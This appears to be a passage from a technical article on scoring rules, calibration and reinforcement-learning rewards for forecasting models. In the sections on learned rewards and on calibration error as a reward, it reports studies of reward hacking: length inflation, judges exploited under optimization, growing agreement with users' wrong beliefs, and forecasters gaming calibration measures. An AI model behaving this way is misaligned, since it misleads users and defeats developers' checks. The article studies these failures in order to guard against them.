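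The gene experiment somewhat overstates the practical damage. Bereket and Leskovec tested every model at the point in training where the other three algorithms did best, but GRPO's reward on held-out data had started to fall much earlier, so a developer watching that reward would have stopped sooner. The experiment used only the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec showed the same bias in simulated advantages.

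In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since trained a much larger model on real events with each of the two scores. Dividing by the spread worsened both the score used for training and the other score, while top-choice accuracy did not change significantly. Most of the decline came from worse calibration.

Ye and colleagues also show that when a question has more than two possible outcomes, training can distort the reports in ways other than overconfidence. With large groups, training pushes the reports toward the true probabilities divided by the spread of scores under each outcome, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spread is twice as large under the first outcome as under each of the others. The model then learns to report about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so it ranks the second outcome as the most likely when the first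 one is. But in their experiments, the reports became too extreme.

The division matters much less when chance does not affect the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division has little effect when rewards are sparse and noise-free, but improves results when they are noisy. Developers who used GRPO for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, therefore had little reason to notice a problem.

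The damage depends on what the algorithm divides by. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, studied an algorithm that uses one spread for a whole batch of questions. This is close to multiplying every score by the same number, and the updates pointed almost exactly the right way. But a common multiplier is harmless only if it applies to the whole reward, and this algorithm also had a second training term with a fixed weight, cross-entropy (the logarithmic score written as a penalty). The division made the score term 3.6 to 15 times too large by comparison. Accuracy ended 2.5 to 3 percentage points below training on cross-entropy alone, and using a leave-one-out average without the division recovered most of the gap.

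Deka found no clear difference in calibration after a standard correction rescaled each trained model's confidence. That correction can undo a uniform exaggeration, but it can't restore distinctions that training has erased, such as the one between a 55% chance and a 95% chance in the artificial model that reported 0.99 for both.

### A reward that training makes proper

Training can also produce honest probabilities from an improper reward. Several recent decision models, which pick from a list of options and assign a probability to each, learn from such a reward. The model draws an option at random according to its probabilities. It receives 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and in both cases the probability it gave that option is subtracted.

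In the rain example, the model draws "rain" with probability $q$ and "dry" with probability $1-q$. Its average reward is $p-q$ when it draws "rain" and $q-p$ when it draws "dry". REINFORCE, the basic training method of this kind, multiplies each reward by the change that would make the drawn option more likely. For a change in $q$, that factor is $1/q$ for "rain" and $-1/(1-q)$ for "dry", so the average push is

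$$q\cdot\frac{p-q}{q} - (1-q)\cdot\frac{q-p}{1-q} = 2(p-q).$$

This is the derivative of the expected Brier score, so training settles at $q=p$. If the reward were correctness alone, the derivative would be $2p-1$, and training would push $q$ to 0 or 1.

Yet the reward is not a proper scoring rule, because its average, $(p-q)(2q-1)$, is highest at a report of 0.6 when the belief is 0.7. An agent that chose its report to maximize this average would therefore understate its confidence. REINFORCE leads to 0.7 instead because it treats each reward as a fixed number and ignores that raising $q$ also raises the amount subtracted.

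*Narrow Decision Models* derives the result for any number of options and explains that such a reward is useful when feedback shows only whether the chosen option was right. For instance, an office that sends a court document to the wrong department learns that it chose wrongly, but not which department was right. If the right answer is known for every example, the developer can apply the Brier score directly and reach the same optimum without the noise of random draws.

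Evidence on whether the noise matters in practice is mixed. On SST-5, a test of judging sentiment on a five-level scale, *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) reports 62.3% and 62.4% accuracy for its two methods based on drawn options, and 62.2% for a method that directly differentiates a weighted Brier score. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), by contrast, training on drawn answers did not improve calibration, while directly differentiating an objective built on the logarithmic score reduced the calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

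### Training language models to forecast events

These methods are well suited to forecasting real events, because the outcomes eventually become known and nobody has to label anything. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, using the Brier score as the reward. They removed the division from GRPO and also tried a related algorithm called ReMax. Their best version averaged seven forecasts per question and had an ECE of 0.042 and a Brier penalty of 0.193, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of one half. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

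Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used proper scores to train Qwen3-32B in *Future-as-Label*. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model outperformed one from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

Developers have to decide what reward to give a response that contains no valid probability. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains models day by day on unresolved questions, gives −1, the lowest possible Brier reward, so a model never gains by giving an invalid answer. With a penalty of −0.2, a model would gain by doing so whenever the chance was close to one half, since an honest report of 0.5 earns −0.25.

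When a question doesn't come with a list of possible answers, the model must supply an answer as well as a confidence, and the reward has to encourage it to get both right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewards correctness plus a Brier term on such questions and uses the Brier term alone on yes-or-no questions. Adding correctness to the reward raised accuracy in its tests and left the Brier score unchanged. The model also answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and otherwise made low-confidence guesses on hard questions.

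Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, which also learns to search for evidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from the betting market Polymarket. For each event, the model searched news articles available by a given date, stated its probabilities, then repeated this for later dates. Each forecast received its own Brier reward once the event was settled.

The table gives results on 230 later events from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026). The Brier penalty here sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and an even forecast over $K$ outcomes scores $1-1/K$. The last column shows how far the average logarithmic score fell below the market's.

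| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier penalty | Log score behind the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even forecast | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.73 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| The same model, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.51 |
| The same model, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.36 |

Before training, the model was right far more often than an even forecast, but its logarithmic score was no better. Training closed a good part of the gap to the market, though the market's score was still comfortably better. The remaining shortfall of 0.40 means that the trained model typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the market did, up from about half before training.

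Ye and colleagues gave different models the same articles to separate the effect of better searching from that of better reporting. On the same articles, the trained model's Brier penalty was about 0.06 lower than the original model's. Switching from the original model's articles to the trained model's lowered the penalty by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, which is what a proper score rewards most directly.

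One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sensible. The survey warns that rewarding a model based on a single outcome can teach it reasoning that merely justifies what happened. It also recommends comparing proper-score training with a separate calibration step, using the same data and computing budget, to find out how much of the gain requires reinforcement learning.

### When responses compete with each other

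In all these examples, a response's reward depends on its own report and the outcome. Some rewards also depend on the other responses in the group, for example when a developer wants varied answers. Subtracting the group average then creates a contest. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with such rewards, GRPO favors responses that lower the rewards of the others, even when it doesn't divide by the spread.

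Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a survey question and 40% no, and a model should answer in the same proportions. Each answer could earn a reward of twice its share among people, minus the fraction of the other responses sampled for that question that gave the same answer. The average reward is highest when the model says yes 60% of the time. But according to Gao and colleagues' formula, a model trained with GRPO settles at saying yes 100% of the time with two responses per question, 80% with four and 73% with eight. The rate never falls below 70%, however many responses are sampled.

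The effect also appeared on real survey questions, in a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and two responses per question. The squared distance between the model's answers and people's answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 afterward, as the model converged on the majority answer. Crediting each response with what it added to the whole group of responses reduced the distance to 0.08.

### When only the best score wins

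Human contests, such as the prize for the best rain forecast, create a similar incentive. If a hundred rivals all report 0.6 and you agree with them, reporting 0.6 gives you about a 1% chance of winning, since a draw decides the tie, while reporting 1 gives you a 60% chance because you win if it rains.

A report of 0.61 would do just as well against these rivals. The prize turns the Brier score into an accuracy threshold at the rivals' report of 0.6. Someone who believes the chance is 0.55 should also report above 0.6, because that wins 55% of the time, while reporting below it wins 45%. Under a Brier reward, this person would expect to do best by reporting 0.55.

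If everybody reasons this way, the forecasts become extreme in both directions. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe the probability is 0.6. If 60 of them report 1 and 40 report 0, each has a 1% chance of winning the prize and nobody gains by switching. An honest report of 0.6 would never win, since one of the extreme groups always has a perfect score. The average of the reports is still 0.6, but readers can't tell from any single report what its author believes.

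Exaggeration is less attractive when a contest has many questions, because a forecaster who gives extreme probabilities on all of them will almost certainly get some badly wrong. It remains useful to someone who has fallen behind and needs a large gain in score to catch up.

### Forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen found this fault in Metaculus tournaments that gave prize money to the top few forecasters. They point out that such prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing information, since anything that helps a rival lowers their own rank.

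Good Judgment Open's scoring is improper for a different reason, which applies even without a prize. The site averages a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question stays open. A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline closes as soon as the event happens, so early forecasts make up more of the average when the event comes soon. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 100 days. The chance that it happens at all is 63%, but the first-day forecast with the best expected score is about 92%, because that forecast counts for half the score if the event happens on the second day and only a hundredth if it never happens.

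Metaculus introduced a new prize system in 2024, after Sempere and Lawsen wrote. On each question, it compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with the average score of the other forecasters, and it adds up the differences over all questions. Forecasters with a positive total share the prize money in proportion to the square of that total. Metaculus describes this as effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters when there are enough independent questions.

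Squaring still rewards some risk-taking, but the effect fades as the total grows. Metaculus multiplies the differences by 100 to get points. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.7 on a question where everyone else reports 0.5, and the others' totals stay fixed. If the forecaster expects 500 points from other questions, the best report is about 0.74, and with 2,000 points it is 0.71. Forecasters still have an incentive to keep information private, because the differences on each question add up to zero, which makes one person's gain somebody else's loss.

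### A lottery that keeps forecasts honest

A contest can have a single winner and still reward honesty if better scores buy a better chance of winning. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) propose such a lottery in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. For one event and $n$ forecasters, with scores $S_i$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1 + S_i - \text{average score of the others}\Bigr).$$

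These probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the average score of the others, and the factor $1/n$ is a positive constant, so the honest report maximizes the chance of winning. With 100 forecasters who all believe and report 0.6, each wins with probability 1%. Someone who reports 1 instead loses 0.16 in expected Brier score and wins with probability 0.84%.

With several events, the organizer runs a lottery like this for each one and awards a point to its winner. The forecaster with the most points wins the prize. A higher score on any event raises a forecaster's chance of winning that point and lowers every rival's, which can never hurt the forecaster's chance of winning the prize. Honesty therefore stays optimal as long as the events are independent.

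The drawback of this method is that luck can decide the winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but that number may need to be very large. With 100 forecasters and 100 events, each forecaster receives one point on average. Someone whose scores are consistently 0.05 better than everyone else's can expect 1.05 points, an advantage usually too small to outweigh luck. An organizer who can afford to pay everyone can avoid this problem by paying each forecaster in proportion to their own proper score.

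## How can systematic errors in predictions be exploited?

Even an honest forecaster with a proper reward can be wrong, and if its errors follow a pattern, someone else can profit from them. An error is systematic if it recurs in cases that someone can recognize beforehand. For example, if an event happens only 60% of the time when a forecaster reports 0.8, anyone who knows this can recognize from the report alone that the forecast is too high.

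A second forecaster also reports 0.8, but the true chance is 0.7 on half of the occasions and 0.9 on the other half. If nobody can tell which is which, these errors are noise that cancels out on average, and no one can act on them. But the same errors are a pattern to someone who notices that the chance is always 0.7 in the morning and 0.9 in the afternoon. That person can exploit this forecaster too, even though its reports are perfectly calibrated.

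### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a contract pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The first forecaster regards 0.8 as a fair price. Anyone who sells the forecaster the contract at that price receives 0.8 and pays out 0.6 on average, for an average profit of 0.2.

A sensible seller would bet more when the forecast is further off. If the forecaster reports $q$ and the event happens with frequency $r$, the seller could sell $q-r$ contracts, or buy if that number is negative. Each contract earns $q-r$ on average, so the average profit is

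$$(q-r)(q-r) = (q-r)^2.$$

Here that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the same amount the forecaster loses under the Brier score by reporting 0.8 (which scores −0.28) instead of 0.6 (−0.24).

The seller needs the forecaster's record but doesn't need to know why the events happen. When Brier's rain forecaster put the chance of rain at 0.8 or more, it rained only half the time. Someone who sold a contract for 0.8 each time, agreeing to pay 1 if it rained, would have earned 0.30 on average.

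The record must be long enough to distinguish a systematic error from chance. Even if a forecaster's reports of 0.8 are correct, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten such events will happen, but less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that 60 or fewer of a hundred will. The seller also needs the pattern to last and the forecaster not to learn from its losses.

### Correcting the forecaster instead

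The same record can be used to improve the forecasts. Recalibration replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 40% of the time. Changing them all to 40% removes their calibration loss without changing how the forecaster grouped the days.

Forecasts that separate cases with different outcomes can be valuable even when their probabilities are wrong. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones has a Brier penalty of 0.0625. Recalibration turns these reports into 100% and 0%, which reduces the penalty to zero.

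The frequencies become known only afterward, but Foster and Hart prove that past frequencies are enough. Their rule replaces each report with the frequency of the event on the previous occasions when the forecaster made the same report. They call this calibeating, because in the long run it beats the forecaster's Brier score by the forecaster's own calibration loss. The result holds even if an adversary picks both the forecasts and the outcomes. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states explicitly that the corrector must see each forecast before issuing its own.

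Learning the frequency along the way has a price. Over $n$ occasions with the same report, the rule's total Brier penalty exceeds that of someone who knew the final frequency all along by at most

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n.$$

After 1,000 reports of 0.8, learning the correction adds at most about 7.5 to the corrector's total loss, while changing 0.8 to 0.6 reduces that loss by 40. After 100 reports the figures are 5.2 and 4, so in the worst case the corrector would still have done better by leaving the reports unchanged. If a forecaster uses many different numbers, the corrector incurs the added loss separately for each one.

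The corrected forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated, in which case a third party could correct them again. Foster and Hart give a second method that uses some randomness to both calibeat the forecaster and be calibrated itself. They extend the results to correcting several forecasters at once and to the logarithmic score.

### What calibration guarantees to people who act on forecasts

Calibration limits how much a person can lose by taking forecasts at face value. Suppose the payoff from each decision lies between −1 and 1, and a person always chooses as if the forecast were the true probability. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) compare this person with someone who ignores the forecasts and always acts on the event's overall frequency. They prove that the first person's average payoff is lower by at most four times the calibration error. If the calibration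 error, which is the average gap between reports and frequencies, is 0.01, following the forecasts lowers the payoff by at most 0.04 per decision.

A good Brier score doesn't offer the same protection. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens on half of all days, and a forecaster always reports 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The average Brier penalty is 0.20, lower than the 0.25 for always reporting one half. A bettor wins 0.9 or loses 0.1 by betting on the event, and wins 0.1 or loses 0.9 by betting against it, so betting on the event is better whenever its chance exceeds 10%. A bettor who ignores the forecasts always bets on the event and earns 0.4 a day on average. One who follows the forecasts earns only 0.3, because they bet against the event whenever the forecaster reports 0, and it still happens on 20% of those days.

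Recalibration would change the reports to 0.2 and 0.8. Both are above 10%, so the bettor would always bet on the event and earn 0.4 again. Calibration removes this bettor's loss but brings no gain, since nothing the forecaster knows would change the bet.

The guarantee is modest in general, because even a constant forecast of the overall frequency satisfies it.

Calibration is also a stricter condition than people who act on forecasts need. A forecaster who reports 0.5 every day and is right on average has zero calibration error. Moving each report by a tiny, different amount toward what actually happened makes every report unique. The observed frequency for each one is then 0 or 1, so the calibration error jumps to nearly 0.5, even though no one who acts on the forecasts is worse off.

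Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose U-calibration error, the most a forecaster can lose, compared with always predicting the overall frequency, under any proper rule with scores between −1 and 1. This error stays small relative to the number of forecasts exactly when every decision maker has this protection. It is at most twice the worst loss among readers with a single threshold for acting, whose costs add up to a proper score. Their method keeps the total error to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts, even for a worst-case sequence, which no method can achieve for calibration error.

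### When the predictions decide which cases arise

These guarantees apply to people who use the predictions without influencing which cases arise. When predicted quality is used to reward another system, that system does influence the cases, because it produces more of whatever the predictor rates highly, including whatever the predictor overrates.

Some overrating would occur even with an unbiased predictor. Suppose ten options are equally good, and each option's estimated quality has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 too high on average. With 100 options the top estimate is about 2.5 too high, and with 1,000 it is 3.2 too high.

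Averaging four independent estimates of each option halves the errors and reduces this effect from 1.54 to 0.77. Discounting the estimates also works. If the options' true qualities vary as much as the errors do, the best guess at an option's quality is half its estimate. The top estimate of ten then averages 2.18, and the chosen option's actual quality averages 1.09. Halving every estimate before choosing therefore makes the winner's estimate correct on average, so estimates can stay calibrated after selection, provided the options come from the population used to set the discount.

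Averaging repeated ratings doesn't remove a persistent bias. If a judge adds 0.5 to its rating for every extra 100 words, the average of four ratings still includes that 0.5. During training, random errors that change with each rating push the system in different directions, whereas a length bonus always pushes it toward longer answers. If a judge always gives the same text the same score, averaging can't remove its other errors either, even if they look random from one text to the next.

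A bettor can profit from a forecaster whose predictions are all 0.2 too high, but an optimizer can't exploit that error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. An optimizer can exploit an error only if it is larger for some behaviors than for others.

The error can do harm even if the reward usually tracks quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the third output is rare, the reward looks sensible on ordinary data because it ranks the best output above the middling one, but an optimizer will pick the third output, which has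 the highest reward and the lowest quality.

### Biases in learned rewards

Developers often train language models with rewards from a reward model, which is a network fitted to people's choices between responses, or from a judge, which is a language model that grades responses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, the gap between such rewards and true quality grew predictably with the strength of optimization. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites conditions under which true quality keeps rising rather than falling.

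The classic example is a reward that favors long answers, which an agent can exploit by writing more. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO against such a reward doubled the average length of its answers on a test of chat quality, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A version that rescaled the reward raised the model's score on the test from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average length almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens, so better answers did not require the extra length.

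In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions using a cruder reward based on citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model reached its 256-token limit before giving an answer. It still answered about 35 questions and got 66% of them right, so it may not have lost much legal ability. The reward is too crude to deploy, but the result shows how much rewarding length can distort a model's output.

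Some newer reward models favor short answers over long ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics in *One Bias After Another*, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model preferred the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalized padding so much that they could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

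The same five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five gave the higher score to the one without the hedge. Training on such a reward teaches a model to sound certain regardless of how likely it is to be right. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias, and the one about length, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, but the bias toward agreeing with the user was hard to reduce this way.

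Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. Its responses became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same, so the penalty caused the shift.

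Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved. Making that distinction requires looking at what a model produces after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published correction efforts they reviewed reported the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had moved.

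### Does calibration survive optimization?

A judge's agreement with people may not carry over to more cases of the same kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers had tuned to match human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time. Optimization makes the problem harder because it selects for cases that were rare when the developers checked the judge.

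Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show this with a simple model. Suppose a judge correctly gives good responses 0, but gives +1 to a kind of bad response that is really worth −1. If the system produces these bad responses 1% of the time, the judge's average error is only 0.02. In the ideal case, training with the usual penalty for moving away from the original system multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$ and rescales, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization. The share of bad responses becomes

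$$\frac{0.01\,e^{\beta}}{0.01\,e^{\beta}+0.99},$$

which is 60% at $\beta=5$ and more than 99% at $\beta=10$. Correcting the judge on typical responses helps little, because 99 in 100 of them contain no error to correct.

As a remedy, Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which means labeling responses that the optimizer would favor. They take these from a system already optimized against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on its rarer responses. In one experiment, a small model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers used eight labeled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained the model against the revised judge. The table compares the results of two ways of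 choosing those eight notes.

| | Before training | Judge corrected on ordinary notes | Judge corrected on envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

If 1.6% of ordinary notes contain three or more invented vital signs, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including at least one such note. The uncorrected judge scored both trained models higher than the original, so its scores would not have revealed the difference. The quality ratings came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians.

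A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief. The model agreed with the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against a judge that favored agreement raised this to 37.7%. The rate stayed above 33% when the researchers corrected the judge with 256 labels from the model's ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% when they used 256 labels from envelope samples. The setting is artificial, since the researchers told the judge to reward agreement and allowed only two answers per question. However, the two corrections differed only in which samples the researchers labeled, so the comparison isolates the effect of that choice.

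Calibration held up better in an experiment from Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model. One judge, their company's decision model, has a component trained to give a probability for each option. The other takes its probabilities from ordinary next-word predictions. They recalibrated both judges in the same way, on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, so the experiment compares a better-calibrated judge with a worse-calibrated one rather than an uncalibrated one.

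The table shows the judges' errors on answers the model produced during training, and the model's accuracy afterward on MATH500, a separate set of problems.

| Reward | ECE during training | Brier penalty | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
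| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision model stayed slightly too cautious throughout, and there was no sign that the trained model was exploiting it. But its 1.3-percentage-point advantage over the ordinary judge in final accuracy could be due to chance. Under GRPO, the training algorithm, an error shared by all answers to a question has no effect, and 57% of the groups of answers were entirely right or entirely wrong. The decision model was also better at ranking answers, so the experiment can't show how much calibration contributed. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each version only once, for 100 steps, and a longer run might have exposed other weaknesses.

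When training used only problems that the model usually failed, the decision model became poorly calibrated. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The trained model doesn't seem to have learned to fool the judge, since the judge still accepted about 10% of wrong answers. Instead, a smaller share of answers were right. The judge accepts 65% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so about 87% of the answers it accepts are right if half of all answers are right, but only 57% if 17% are.

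This kind of failure is easier to repair than one that appears only under optimization, because it shows up in ordinary answers to hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred such answers, though they haven't tried this. In a separate test on computer code, 100 new labels lowered the decision model's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. Errors that appear only under optimization require new labels as the trained system changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the divergence from true quality, but each round helps less than the last.

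## Can calibration error itself serve as the reward?

People who want calibrated forecasts could reward an agent with minus its calibration error. This is attractive because an honest forecaster can then approach a perfect score even when events are unpredictable. Someone who reports 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin earns a Brier reward of −0.25 on each toss, but their ECE falls toward 0 as the tosses accumulate. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure complete if the average error of correct probabilities approaches 0 as the number of events grows. They show that no nontrivial proper scoring rule is complete.

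Calibration error is measured over a set of forecasts. The Brier score treats each forecast separately, so today's report can't change yesterday's score. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares averages within groups of similar reports. The agent's reports determine the groups, and within a group, a forecast that was too high cancels one that was too low. Properness only compares reports on a single question, so it doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting this.

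### Always stating the base rate

The simplest way to game the expected calibration error (ECE) is to report the event's overall frequency every time. In a finite sample, this constant forecast can have a lower ECE than honest reports.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster knows each one. Honest reports are all different, so if only identical reports are grouped together, each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1 and is off by at least 1/3. If the forecaster always reports 0.5 instead, all the outcomes fall into one group, where their random variation mostly averages out, so the calibration error is smaller than for honest reports.

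The table shows the expected results for 1,000 events. It adds the ECE, computed over ten equal-width groups, and a forecaster who always reports 0.55, which is too high.

| Reports | ECE, identical reports grouped | ECE, ten groups | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.48 | 0.025 | −0.241 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.013 | −0.250 |
| Always 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.253 |

When calibration error is computed by grouping only identical reports, even the miscalibrated constant forecast scores better than the honest forecaster. The Brier score ranks the three correctly, with the honest forecaster first, the constant 0.5 second and the miscalibrated constant last. The honest forecaster leads the constant 0.5 by 0.009, which is the variance of the true probabilities, because the constant forecast ignores how those probabilities differ from case to case.

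Using ten groups reduces the honest forecaster's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that if honest reports are spread over $m$ groups, the sampling error from $n$ forecasts is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a constant report. Here the honest reports fall into four groups, so their error is about twice that of a constant report.

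The advantage of a constant report doesn't depend on this example. Suppose a forecaster replaces every report $q_t$ with the average of all its reports. The new ECE is the absolute value of one overall sum, while the old one adds up the absolute values of the group sums:

$$\frac1T\Bigl|\sum_t (q_t-y_t)\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{\text{groups}}\Bigl|\sum_{t\in\text{group}}(q_t-y_t)\Bigr|.$$

So the replacement never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes are. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for the other calibration measures known at the time. A language model trained on this reward would score well by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

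### Making up for past luck

A forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast can also misreport later forecasts to balance its record if chance has made its earlier ones look wrong.

Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence that repeats in blocks of three: a fair coin toss (heads counts as 1), an event that certainly doesn't happen, and an event that certainly does. The honest reports are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 3,000 rounds there are 1,000 tosses, and the number of heads typically misses 500 by about 13. This miss grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, $T$. (Errors in this part of the literature are usually totals, so one divides by $T$ to compare them with the ECE above.)

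A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the toss. If the coin lands heads, it reports 0.5 again for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one. If the coin lands tails, it reports 0 for the impossible event and 0.5 for the certain one. Every block then contains two reports of 0.5, one with outcome 1 and one with outcome 0. The total calibration error is exactly zero, even though a third of the forecasts assign 0.5 to an event whose outcome is certain. Under the Brier score, this strategy would double the average penalty, from 0.083 to 0.167.

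For the ECE, the difference can be much larger. If, for example, every coin has a different bias between 1/4 and 3/4, each honest report forms its own group and is off by at least 1/4. The honest forecaster's total error then grows in proportion to $T$, while the strategic forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 and still gets zero.

*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) shows that a forecaster can repair its record even when the sequence contains no certainties, only fair coin flips. The strategy works on the smooth calibration error, which avoids the ECE's sharp boundaries between groups. This measure multiplies each miss $y_t-q_t$ by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the report, adds up the results, and uses whichever weights make the total largest. The weights may change only gradually as the report changes, so opposite misses at nearby reports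 largely cancel.

Suppose there are 10,000 tosses. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 throughout and ends with an average error of about 40. The strategic forecaster goes through these steps:

1. It reports 0.5 for the first 5,000 tosses. Suppose 2,530 land heads, a surplus of 30.
2. It then raises its report to about 0.536. An increase of 0.006 would cancel the surplus over the remaining 5,000 tosses, and the other 0.030 is a safety margin. The coin is still fair, so each report is now too high by 0.036 on average, and the surplus disappears after about 830 tosses.
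3. As soon as the total miss is within 1 of zero, the forecaster starts again from step 1 with the tosses that remain.

After the first pass, the reports of 0.5 were too low by a total of 30, and those of 0.536 were too high by about as much. The weights on the two reports can differ by at most 0.036, so the remaining error is at most about 2. Each pass uses at least half of the remaining tosses, so there are at most roughly $\log_2 T$ passes. For a million tosses, the total error is perhaps 50, compared with 400 for the honest forecaster.

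Haghtalab and colleagues extend the strategy to any sequence of independent events with known probabilities. The strategic forecaster's expected error is at most of order $(\log T)^{3/2}$, compared with order $\sqrt{T}$ for the honest forecaster when the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If the probabilities drift, the strategy can be even simpler. For example, when events are rarer in the first half than overall, the forecaster reports the same number throughout, chosen between the two averages. That number is too high at the halfway point but would be too low by the end, so the running sum of forecasts minus outcomes passes through zero at some point in between.

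The harm to readers varies. In the coin example, the false reports are off by less than four percentage points, and the distortion shrinks as $T$ grows. In the block example, they are off by fifty points. Both strategies need feedback between forecasts, unlike the constant forecast. A weather forecaster gets that feedback, but a model answering a batch of questions may not.

### Calibration without knowledge

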